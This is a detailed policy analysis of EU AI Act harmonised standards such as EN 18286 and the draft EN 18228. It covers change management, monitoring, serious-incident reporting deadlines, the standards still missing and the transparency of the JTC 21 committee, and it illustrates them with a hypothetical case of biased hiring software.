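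The draft requires a process for managing changes, including unintended ones. Suppose that in January 2028 the AI company replaces its model with a newer version and the firm overlooks the notice. The new model's summaries mention career breaks more often, and women drop in the rankings. The replacement may still be a substantial modification even though the firm did not decide on it, because the definition does not require a decision by the provider. If the firm goes back to the old model, it returns to the system it originally assessed.

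### Systems that keep learning

Some systems continue to learn from new data after sale. Providers could hardly sell them if every update could require a new assessment, so Article 43 of the Act makes an exception. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

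Clause 9.3.4 of the draft shows what such a description can contain:

- the changes the provider expects, including changes in performance
- a way to tell the versions apart
- a step-by-step procedure for each update, with the data, test methods and acceptance limits
- an assessment of the risks, including the cumulative effect of all the changes

Suppose the firm wants to retrain its ranking program every month on the recruiters' latest decisions. Before the first assessment, it writes down which data it will use and commits to releasing a new version only if it passes the original tests, including the minimum score of 0.8. If a new version scores 0.83 and passes the other tests, the firm can release it without a new assessment. The firm must hold back a version that scores 0.78 and keep the old one in use. Releasing it would depart from the plan, and the firm could no longer rely on the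 exception.

The cumulative assessment guards against gradual decline. If the ratio falls in monthly steps from 0.90 to 0.87, 0.84 and then 0.81, each drop looks harmless and every version passes. A firm that compares each version only with the previous one could miss that it has lost almost all its margin in three months. Retraining on recruiters' decisions makes such a decline more likely, because recruiters mostly choose from the top of the list and their choices then reinforce the program's existing ranking.

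Most of Clause 9.3.4 is optional, because it uses the verb "can". But a provider that wants the exception for planned changes must describe them in its technical documentation, because Article 43 requires it. Annex ZA of the draft also omits Clause 9.3.4, so following the clause gives no presumption of conformity. A provider that plans to retrain its system monthly, for example, would have to justify that plan on its merits.

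### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 of the Act requires post-market monitoring, and Clause 9.4 of the draft describes how to organise it. The firm must actively collect and review experience with the program, not just wait for complaints, from the first sale until nobody uses it any more. It must use suitable indicators to track whether its measures against risks are working. It must also draw on feedback from affected people, such as job applicants, although consulting them before the sale is optional.

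The firm's main difficulty is that the supermarket chain holds most of the data. Where a provider cannot detect problems without the deployer, and monitoring is necessary to reduce risk, the draft requires the provider to include suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions for use. The provider must also consider specifying what the deployer should measure, which tools to use and what skills the staff need. The firm might ask the chain to compare shortlisting rates for women and men every month and share the results. Where applicable, the instructions must explain how applicants can give feedback, for example through a form on the chain's recruitment page.

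Article 26 of the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system on the basis of those instructions, and inform the provider where relevant. A deployer that ignores a monitoring duty in the instructions therefore risks breaching the Act.

The firm has to define in advance what counts as a breach of its quality objectives. The draft suggests counting single events, a series of events over a period, gradual shifts in performance, and values outside a tolerance range. The firm might treat any month as a breach if the ratio is below 0.8 and at least 1,000 women and 1,000 men applied.

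### Nonconformities and corrective action

In February 2028, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to the supermarket chain. The program shortlists 210 of the women and 300 of the men, so the ratio is 0.70. Under the firm's own rule, that ratio is a nonconformity, a failure to fulfil a requirement.

Clause 9.6 requires the firm to bring the problem under control and deal with the consequences. The firm could switch back to the old language model and ask the chain to reconsider the February applicants. The draft does not specify what a provider owes people a faulty system has already rejected.

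The firm also has to find out how far the problem extends. If it sells a second program that uses the same language model, it must check that one too. It then has to determine the cause and consider corrective action, which the draft defines as action to eliminate the cause and prevent a recurrence. Switching back to the old model corrects the February problem but doesn't remove its cause, which is that nobody at the firm was responsible for reading the supplier's notices. Corrective action would be to assign someone that task and block any new model version until it has passed the tests. The firm must later review whether the corrective action worked.

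### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

Some failures must also go to the authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
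- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that reporting should give authorities an early warning of harmful patterns and make providers accountable.

For hiring software, the most likely serious incident is unlawful discrimination. A ratio of 0.70 does not prove it, because EU equality law can allow a neutral-looking practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage if the employer has a legitimate aim and the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The firm therefore needs someone with legal knowledge to examine the figures quickly, as the deadlines are short.

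The draft has the same numbers of days as Article 73 of the Act as adopted in 2024, but it omits one case:

| Type of incident | October 2025 draft | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | Not mentioned | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days | 15 days |

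A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. Software that disadvantages women in the same way in three or more countries could qualify. The firm would then have two days to report it, although a reader of the draft would expect fifteen days.

The draft is also vague about when the reporting period starts. It requires the provider to report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or considers a link reasonably plausible, but it lists the deadlines without a starting point. A reader could conclude that the days run from when the provider finds the link. Under Article 73, they run from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. These deadlines are outer limits, because the provider must report immediately once it has established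 a link or a reasonable likelihood of one.

Suppose the supermarket chain's lawyers study the February figures on Wednesday 1 March 2028 and conclude that the program has led the chain to discriminate unlawfully against women. The chain tells the firm on Monday 6 March. If the reporting period starts when the firm becomes aware, the firm must report by 21 March. On Wednesday 8 March the firm's engineers trace the change to the new language model. A link is now at least reasonably likely, so the firm must report at once rather than wait the remaining thirteen days.

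The words "where applicable, the deployer" leave some doubt about the starting date. They probably refer to cases in which the deployer itself must report the incident, for instance because it cannot reach the provider. On a stricter reading, the period began when the chain became aware on 1 March and ends on 16 March. If the infringement was widespread, the deadline on this reading would be 3 March, before the firm had heard anything. The Act reduces this problem by requiring deployers to inform the provider immediately when they identify a serious incident, which the chain failed to do. The draft requires the firm to have procedures through which deployers can report incidents to it and suspend use of the system. A cautious firm would count from the earlier date and first send an incomplete report, which both the draft and Article 73 allow.

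CEN and CENELEC may have corrected these points in the published edition. A provider should take its reporting deadlines from Article 73 until it has checked that edition. Annex ZA of the draft does not list Article 73, so a provider that reports late cannot expect to rely on the presumption of conformity.

The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under Article 73, it must inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The firm will want to switch back to the old language model as soon as possible, since more women may miss out on an interview each day it waits. It should first tell the authority what it plans to do, and preserve the logs and a record of the faulty configuration.

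## Which standards are still missing, and what can be used in their place?

Under EN 18286, a provider has to run a risk management system, test its AI system against limits it has set in advance, and have procedures for its data. Other standards are meant to explain how to judge a risk, how to measure robustness and how representative data must be. The Commission had cited none of these other standards when it cited EN 18286 in October 2026.

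### What JTC 21 is still writing

JTC 21 plans six more European standards for the essential requirements, plus a standard on logging developed jointly with the international committee. In the table below, the dates for EN 18228 come from iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* and CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, and those for EN 18229-1 come from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*. The other rows follow ETUC's February 2026 newsletter, so those drafts have probably advanced since then.

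| Standard | Subject | Article | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Public enquiry opened on 7 May 2026; publication forecast for 30 March 2027 |
| EN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | Under revision in February 2026; due to go to the Commission by 15 June, before the enquiry |
| EN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Same as EN 18284 |
| EN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | Public enquiry opened on 28 May 2026; publication forecast for 30 May 2027 |
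| EN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | 12, in part | Enquiry due to close on 10 February 2026 |
| EN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Final working group draft due to go to the Commission in February 2026, before the enquiry |
| EN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | No stage reported in February 2026 |
| Not known | Conformity assessment | 43 | No stage reported in February 2026 |

The enquiry on EN 18228 was due to close at the end of July. But DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a German public consultation on the same draft from 11 September to 11 November. DIN may have published its translation late, but if the European enquiry also ran into the autumn, publication in March 2027 looks optimistic.

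The finished standards will probably contain fewer specific numbers than many providers hope for. The Joint Research Centre expected the accuracy standard to explain how to choose measures and thresholds, because no committee could set them for every high-risk system. A provider of hiring software will therefore probably still have to set and justify its own limit on wrong rankings. The Centre thought a minimum list of items to log was feasible, such as times, software versions and user actions. The dataset standard is to define ways of measuring whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. The bias standard covers only bias that the provider or deployer did not intend.

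### How EN 18286 depends on the missing standards

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has no normative references, which are other documents whose content a provider must apply to conform. A provider can therefore conform to EN 18286 before the other standards exist, and CEN and CENELEC could publish it first.

The standards are meant to work together. For example, the hiring-software firm requires the shortlisting rate for women to be at least 0.8 times the rate for men. EN 18286 requires the firm to have such a limit and to write it into the test plan. EN 18283 is to cover how the firm assesses bias, and EN 18228 is to cover how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Until those two standards are available, the firm could choose a poor measure and a lenient limit and still have an orderly quality management system.

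The drafts of EN 18286 and EN 18228 are also inconsistent with each other. The draft of EN 18286 takes its definition of "verification" from an early version of EN 18228. A note to that definition lists ways to verify measures that protect fundamental rights, including consulting affected groups and asking independent experts to review the measures. The May 2026 draft of EN 18228 omits this note. The draft of EN 18286 also refers readers to Annex F of EN 18228 for more on fundamental rights, but the May draft has no Annex F and covers the subject in Annex C. CEN and CENELEC may have corrected these points in the published EN 18286, though EN 18228 can still change after its enquiry.

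EN 18228 has a normative reference to EN 18229-1, which is due two months later. Unless JTC 21 removes the reference, nobody can fully conform to EN 18228 until EN 18229-1 is available.

### EN 18228 and acceptable risk

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to reduce the remaining risk of a high-risk system until it is "judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who judges or by what criteria. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required providers to reduce risks by design "as far as possible". Critics found this unworkable, since a company can nearly always reduce a risk a little further at some cost. The final text requires reduction as far as is "technically feasible", which leaves much the same problem.

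CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of EN 18228, builds on product safety methods and borrows some of its terms from the risk management standard for medical devices. Applied to hiring software, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The firm's management adopts a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the firm derives its criteria from that policy.
2. The firm looks for hazards in the intended purpose, the foreseeable misuse and the characteristics of the program. One hazard is that the program deducts points for gaps in employment.
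3. It estimates how likely each harm is and how severe, and compares the result with its criteria.
4. It controls the risks in a fixed order of preference. Under Article 9 it should first change the design, for example by removing the deduction. It should then add safeguards, such as a recruiter's check, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.
5. It tests the measures and evaluates the remaining risks, individually and together.
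6. It keeps collecting information after the sale and acts on it.

Fundamental rights fit this method less well than physical dangers do, and the draft's definitions show why.

The draft defines harm as injury or damage to health, or "interference with fundamental rights". Interference does not require any loss. Reading someone's private data without consent already interferes with their privacy, even if nothing else happens. People's feelings can be taken into account, but they do not determine whether interference has occurred. For instance, covert surveillance can interfere with privacy even if its target never notices.

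The draft defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. But some AI systems interfere with a right whenever they work as intended, and the relevant question is then whether the law permits the interference. For example, software that recognises faces in a crowd processes the biometric data of everyone who walks past, so the probability is close to 100%, and most of these people experience no visible consequence from which to estimate severity.

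The draft therefore distinguishes between absolute rights, such as freedom from torture, which nobody may ever limit, and qualified rights, such as privacy, with which the law permits interference under certain conditions. No interference with an absolute right is acceptable, although no test can prove that the probability of interference is zero. For a qualified right, a court asks whether the interference has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and whether it is necessary and proportionate. Meeting a criterion such as "fewer than one applicant in a thousand" does not establish any of these conditions.

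#### What changed in the drafts

According to an earlier scope statement in DIN's *AI Risk Management*, the standard would include methods for determining whether a package of risk management measures was good enough. The narrower May 2026 draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It is also intended only for providers, whereas the earlier scope included people who use AI products or are affected by them.

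The change followed a long dispute over the text. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, JTC 21 held an internal ballot on a draft in June 2025, and ETUC's experts met on 13 June to prepare comments. The working group finished its text in December, and the revised scope was still awaiting approval in February 2026. The comments are confidential, so who asked for the new scope, and why, is not public.

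There are good reasons to leave acceptable risk levels open. The standard has to cover hiring software, exam marking and border control, and no single figure could suit them all. The provider also knows its system better than a committee does. But the provider earns money from selling the system, and it would be deciding how much interference other people have to bear. The draft defines acceptable risk as a level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", and a small software firm has no obvious way to find out what those values are.

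The draft contains some safeguards. The criteria must be objective, and the provider keeps its risk management records in a file. One annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights and another covers the evidence behind the criteria, but both are informative, so they create no requirements. The draft's broad definition of vulnerable groups includes everyone under 18 and can include people whose livelihood depends on the AI system's decisions, so many of the supermarket's job applicants would qualify.

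Gornet (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, raises the more basic objection that standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and a judge must determine them. Gornet still considers standards useful for spreading good practice.

Gornet is right about outcomes, since a provider could follow every clause of EN 18228 and still lose a discrimination case. But the presumption of conformity would concern Article 9, which requires the provider to manage risks, not to obtain a ruling that no right has been violated. The standard's greater weakness is that it lets providers choose their own criteria. If one firm accepts a shortlisting ratio of 0.8 and another accepts 0.65, both may conform, and the standard will be of little help to an authority that finds 0.65 too low.

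### How much time providers would have

EN 18286 was cited about twelve weeks after publication. If the Commission needs as long for the next two standards, providers would have the following time between citation and the start of the high-risk rules:

| Standard | Publication | Citation | Before 2 December 2027 (Annex III) | Before 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | July 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 13½ months | 21½ months |
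| EN 18228 | 30 March 2027 (forecast) | About 20 June 2027 | 5½ months | 13½ months |
| EN 18229-1 | 30 May 2027 (forecast) | About 20 August 2027 | 3½ months | 11½ months |

The standards on datasets and bias would probably come even later. The draft of EN 18228 went to the Commission in December 2025 and reached public enquiry almost five months later. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months to go from the start of its enquiry to citation. If JTC 21 met its target of 15 June 2026 for datasets and bias, and both steps take as long for these standards, the Commission would cite them in October or November 2027, only weeks before the Annex III rules apply. This is a rough estimate based on two cases.

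The Commission's original plan of November 2025 allowed six months' preparation for Annex III systems and twelve for AI in regulated products. On these forecasts, EN 18228 would leave providers of Annex III systems slightly less than six months, and EN 18229-1 would leave them clearly less. Makers of medical devices and other regulated products would have roughly the twelve months planned.

Providers can start before citation. Working from the published text would give them eight months with EN 18228 and six with EN 18229-1. They can already buy the enquiry draft of EN 18228, which DIN lists from €173.40. By starting early, they risk building procedures around clauses that later change.

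Both forecast publication dates also fall after 28 February 2027, when the Commission's standardisation request expires. The Commission will have to extend or replace the request unless CEN and CENELEC finish sooner, for instance by using the October 2025 shortcut to skip the Formal Vote. Skipping the vote on EN 18228 could mean giving legal effect to a text whose hardest question is still in dispute.

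### Other standards and the provider's own solutions

EN 18228 is voluntary, so a provider can use other means if it justifies them as Clause 4.4 of EN 18286 requires. CEN-CENELEC's June notice goes too far in presenting conformity with EN 18228 as a future requirement for all high-risk systems.

A provider could use other standards and drafts in the meantime. For a program that reads job applications, the planned ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating language software, covers how to choose and interpret accuracy measures. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging, and ISO/IEC 42105 will offer guidance on human oversight. The Joint Research Centre considered parts of the ISO/IEC 27000 family, which covers information security, applicable to AI as well. For risk management, a provider could use the draft of EN 18228 itself.

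None of these texts gives a presumption of conformity, and proving that they are adequate takes legal and technical staff that small firms often lack. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing. They call harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act.

JTC 21 is also preparing a technical report that explains how its standards fit together and which parts of the Act they support. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the report will contain no requirements or guidance and will not give a presumption of conformity.

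### Common specifications

Article 41 allows the Commission to write the missing rules itself, as common specifications. It must first have requested a harmonised standard, and at least one of these conditions must apply:

- no European standards body accepted the request
- the standards did not arrive by the deadline
- the standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights concerns
- the standards do not comply with the request

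Another condition is that the Official Journal contains no reference to a harmonised standard covering the requirements, and the Commission does not expect to publish one within a reasonable period. Before drafting, the Commission must inform the member states' committee on standardisation that it considers the conditions met. It must also consult the Act's advisory forum, which brings together industry, small firms, civil society and researchers. A committee of member states then votes on the text.

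The Commission can easily show that CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of 31 August 2025. It would struggle to show that no reference is expected within a "reasonable period" as long as EN 18228 and EN 18229-1 seem likely to appear in the first half of 2027. Its case is stronger for cybersecurity, where there is little visible progress. If EN 18228 turned out to protect fundamental rights poorly, the third condition would apply, but the Commission would presumably also have to refuse to cite the standard.

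Common specifications are nearly as valuable to providers as a cited standard. They give a presumption of conformity with the essential requirements they cover, and they could allow self-assessment for biometric systems. But they are less voluntary, because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Article 40 imposes no such test on a provider that ignores a harmonised standard. The Commission must also repeal common specifications once it cites a standard on the same requirements. Common specifications under Article 41 cannot cover Article 17, so the Commission could not have used them to replace EN 18286.

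Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief by Sweden's National Board of Trade, points to an unresolved copyright problem. The brief also warns against common specifications that are inaccessible or incompatible with international rules. Copyright would matter most if the Commission wanted to reuse JTC 21's drafts, because CEN and CENELEC reserve the rights to them. Without the drafts, Commission officials would have to settle the same technical questions that JTC 21 has worked on for years.

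### The reform proposal of October 2026

The Commission's proposal of 6 October 2026 for a new Standardisation Regulation would add some options between a finished standard and none at all. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) lists the main changes:

- Interim deliverables could support conformity while work on the full standard continues.
- The Commission could make greater use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under defined conditions and safeguards.
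- Other standards organisations could contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised.
- The rules would clarify that common specifications are a targeted fallback.

The proposal also covers free access to standards and the participation of small firms and civil society. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission also wants to set up an Expert Centre on European Standardisation to provide "strategic steering".

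Interim deliverables would matter most for AI. If the option had existed in 2026, the Commission might have let providers rely on a stable part of EN 18228, such as the steps for identifying hazards, while experts were still debating acceptable risk. The danger is the same as with the October 2025 shortcut, since an unfinished text would gain legal effect. Outside specifications could also fill gaps quickly, but those written for a global market may barely address the EU's fundamental rights.

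The reform will probably come too late for the first set of AI standards and is more likely to help with later editions. Parliament and Council still have to examine it, and its scope is wide. KAN, a German body for occupational safety in standardisation, reports in *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* that the Commission planned it alongside revisions of the New Legislative Framework and the rules on market surveillance. Even the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was urgent, took eight months from proposal to entry into force. At that speed, the reform would become law in June 2027, six months before the Annex III rules apply.

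### General-purpose AI models

Article 40 also provides for harmonised standards on the duties of companies that develop general-purpose AI models. No such standard exists, and the Commission does not appear to have requested one. The Joint Research Centre noted in 2024 that the first request left these duties out, and the June 2025 request covers the same ten subjects. The Act requires the Commission to request standards for these models only "as applicable", which leaves it some freedom.

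The developers instead use a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Until a harmonised standard is available, developers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but this does not give them the presumption of conformity that following a cited standard would. A developer that does not follow the code has to show the Commission other adequate means of compliance.

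The code partly overlaps with EN 18286. Its Commitment 8 concerns responsibility for systemic risk within the company. According to the European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026), developers must allocate four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The draft of EN 18286 requires only a specific role that oversees risk management and approves the measures, so the code distinguishes more clearly between owning a risk and checking how well the company manages it.

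A product built on a model is not compliant just because the model's developer follows the code. The Joint Research Centre wanted the missing standards to work for high-risk systems built on such models. In 2024, it noted that existing international standards did not cover many systems based on generative AI.

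## Who wrote the standard, and who can read it?

In JTC 21, experts write the texts and national standards bodies vote on them, so a company, a charity or the Commission can influence a standard a lot without a vote.

### How the committee works

Five working groups share the work. The table follows ETUC's newsletter of November 2025 and the Commission's account of the second group.

| Working group | Subject | Work for the AI Act |
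|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strategic Advisory Group | Coordination and inclusiveness; the technical report on how the standards fit together |
| 2 | Operational aspects | Quality management (EN 18286), risk management (EN 18228), conformity assessment |
| 3 | Engineering aspects | Datasets (EN 18284), bias (EN 18283), logging (EN ISO/IEC 24970) |
| 4 | Foundational and societal aspects | Logging, transparency and oversight (EN 18229-1); accuracy and robustness (EN 18229-2) |
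| 5 | Cybersecurity aspects | Cybersecurity (EN 18282) |

A convenor leads each group and judges when it has reached consensus. Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, and does not require unanimity. StandICT.eu, a project that supports European standardisation experts, names two Germans, Christian Grafenauer and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, as convenors on its page about EN 18286. The committee's Danish secretariat organises meetings and circulates documents, but this role gives Denmark no extra vote.

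The voting rules count both members and population, so Germany's vote equals Malta's in the first tally and outweighs it in the second. Companies' best route to a vote is through the national mirror committees. A company with offices in ten countries can try to join a committee in each, but a charity with three employees will struggle to follow even one.

#### The Commission's observers

Seven European Commission officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers and counsellors, according to the Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. Five work in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. The other two are less active and deal with cybersecurity and the coordination of digital standards.

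Commission officials have more influence than their status suggests, because the Commission later decides whether to cite the standard. If an official tells a working group that a clause will not satisfy Article 17, the group has a strong reason to change it. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and sent comments. They mainly objected to the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

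For the final review of the AI standards, the Commission again chose to use its own staff instead of the outside consultants who usually do this work. It planned to apply the consultants' checklist, which includes a criterion that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. But EN 18286, like Article 17, contains requirements on competence and resources. Since the Commission cited the standard, it must have interpreted the criterion loosely or set it aside.

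#### Consumers, workers, small firms and the environment

Under the Standardisation Regulation, the EU helps to fund European organisations that represent four kinds of interest in standard-setting. People in the field call them "Annex III organisations", after Annex III of that regulation, not Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses. They can attend meetings, comment and lead groups, but they cannot vote. The grants below are yearly averages for all their work on standards, not just AI.

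| Organisation | Represents | EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS (Small Business Standards) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Holds the convenorship of working group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in all working groups |
| ECOS (Environmental Coalition on Standards) | Environmental interests | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC (European Trade Union Confederation) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

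An organisation for small firms leads the group that wrote EN 18286. Other civil society organisations take part, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights online, and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures, the cost of attending and a shortage of people who understand standardisation still make it hard for such groups to take part, even though grants cover most of the four organisations' costs.

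### Who sits on the committee

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, published a study of who the members of JTC 21 work for. The group classed 55% of the 143 members it counted as representatives of companies or consultancies, and argued that large technology companies in particular had too many seats.

Outsiders cannot easily check such a count, because CEN and CENELEC keep the list of experts on a platform that requires a login, and the list shows only which national body appointed each person. The Commission says that even its own officials cannot see the experts' other affiliations on the platform. An outsider has to find each expert's employer from other sources and then decide how to classify consultants, whose clients may be companies, ministries or both.

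Before the study appeared, the European Commission (2025) told the campaigners that experts in fundamental rights were taking part in the AI work "much more than for other product safety regulations". In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it defended the presence of industry, arguing that companies have the technical knowledge needed to turn legal requirements into technical specifications and are also the main users of those specifications.

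In March 2025 the committee's inclusiveness task group sent the experts a questionnaire about their nationality, gender and the interests they represent. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts.

The gap between these apparently contradictory results is small. If Corporate Europe Observatory's count is right, about 65 of the 143 members were not from companies or consultancies, and a majority would have been 72. Seven or eight consultants describing themselves as independent would be enough to close that gap. The committee's membership may also have changed between the two counts. The Commission did not say how many experts answered the questionnaire, and the results are on the same closed platform.

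Neither count measures influence. Both include experts whose employers pay for every meeting, volunteers who read drafts at the weekend, people who edit the text and people who never comment, and give them all equal weight. Industry can strongly affect a working group without a majority, and a large civil society presence may achieve little if its members cannot attend the meetings where the group settles disputed clauses. Knowing who proposed each change and who paid for their time would help, but CEN and CENELEC treat the working documents as confidential.

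### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 12 May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory sent the Commission a legal paper it had commissioned from an outside lawyer and asked for the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of working group 2. It complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July. The Commission replied to the request on 28 August, saying it did not hold these documents.

The complaint was against the Commission, because the Ombudsman has no power over private associations such as CEN and CENELEC. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the Commission has to ensure that their makers work openly. It wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups:

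- publication of the experts' affiliations
- a duty on consultants to declare their interests and name the clients they represent
- public minutes and working documents
- a better balance between industry and the rest of society

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contains thirteen questions for the Commission and a request to inspect internal documents. She was troubled by an earlier statement in which the Commission denied responsibility for the content that the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it". That was hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's ruling in *James Elliott*, which refers to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of their work.

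#### The Commission's reply

In February 2026 the European Commission confirmed that it is responsible for closely monitoring the standardisation process and checking the finished standards, which was more than it had conceded a year earlier. It still maintained that the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content and that it may not interfere with that content as long as the text complies with the law.

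CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate in the work. Under its code of conduct, participants who use information missing from the official minutes may not reveal who else attended, or whom those people work for, without their consent. The Commission argued that minutes and drafts are not part of EU law, and that releasing preparatory material would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. It said EU law therefore obliged it to refuse access.

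CEN and CENELEC sent their own answer, which the Commission attached. They pointed out that anyone can comment during the public enquiry through the national bodies. They also said they had done more to inform the public about AI than is usual for other standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

The Commission rejected the expert-group rules as unsuitable because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems. This objection is fair, but it applies only to the conflict-of-interest rule. A committee can let a software company's engineer help write a standard and still publish the engineer's employer. The Commission's only argument against publishing the groups' composition was that somebody would first have to assess the effect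 on CEN-CENELEC's business model. A list of employers seems unlikely to reduce sales of standards, although free access to drafts might.

#### The outcome

The reply settled some of the Ombudsman's questions but not the one about openness. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she thanked the Commission for its cooperation and for the documents, some of which it had obtained from the standards bodies, and asked for a meeting by mid-June about what legal means it has to demand more transparency. She noted that the Court of Justice had ruled on access to finished standards but had taken no position on minutes and participant lists.

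The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviews the substance of the standards before approving them, and is working to increase the participation of civil society.

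The rest is advice. The Ombudsman stressed that procedures for designing measures of this importance should be transparent, encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested ways to do so. Two days later she announced the result under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*. The headline is accurate, but a reader could wrongly take it to mean that the Commission had lost. The suggestions do not bind the Commission, or CEN and CENELEC, which were not parties to the case.

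The decision came six weeks after EN 18286 was cited, so it could not affect how experts wrote that standard. It could still matter for EN 18228 and the standards on datasets and bias, whose hardest questions directly concern fundamental rights.

### Private bodies and fundamental rights

Making the committee completely open would not answer the objection that a private body should not be making these decisions at all. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, that its real rule-making would arguably take place in standardisation. Gornet's objection that only a judge can determine whether fundamental rights have been violated is part of the same criticism.

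Critics argue that because the Act's requirements are vague, someone has to decide, for example, how many qualified applicants a program may wrongly reject, and that this is a choice about how to distribute harm. The European Ombudsman similarly wrote that the Commission's request leaves CEN and CENELEC with "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. EU case law going back to the 1950s restricts the institutions' power to give outside bodies wide discretion. A lawyer commissioned by Corporate Europe Observatory drew the more modest conclusion that, under the treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, if harmonised standards have legal effect, the process for making them must respect the rule of law, above all through transparency and rights of participation.

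Consumer and disability organisations have proposed structural remedies. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper by the European consumer organisation, proposes that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board check that each new product law does not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum went further at a hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee, according to the committee's published highlights (EESC, 2026). He argued that the EU should not outsource harmonised standards at all, and that an accountable body with balanced representation should develop them. He named the US Access Board, a federal agency that writes accessibility standards, as a model.

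Defenders of the present system have three replies, and they differ in strength.

They point out first that Parliament and Council set the requirements, while a standard only describes one way to meet them. For EN 18286 this is largely true, because Article 17 already lists the subjects and the standard leaves others to set limits for bias and error. But the drafters also made some choices that are not technical and that a legislature might have made differently. Under the October 2025 draft, a provider need only consider consulting affected people, does not have to give its staff a reporting channel, and does not have to tell rejected applicants that its program was faulty.

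The Commission also reviews the standard, and member states and Parliament can object. The Ombudsman found that the review has substance, but the Commission receives a finished text, which it can refuse or restrict but not rewrite. Refusing a standard that is already late leaves providers without one, so the Commission is under pressure to accept an adequate text even if it would have preferred a better one. Parliament's objection comes later still, once the reference is in the Official Journal.

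The remaining reply is that standards are voluntary, but the Ombudsman had already written that following a harmonised standard can in practice be the only way to demonstrate compliance. How far that holds depends on the subject. A provider of hiring software assesses itself and could design its own quality management system at a tolerable cost, so it has a real choice about how to meet Article 17. A provider of biometric systems has considerably less choice, because it usually needs a notified body if it doesn't use harmonised standards.

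On balance, the objection is weak against EN 18286 and much stronger against the standards on risk and bias. A public agency would not necessarily do better. It would need the same engineers, most of whom work for companies, and would face the same lack of agreed test methods. But it could offer published minutes and someone Parliament can question.

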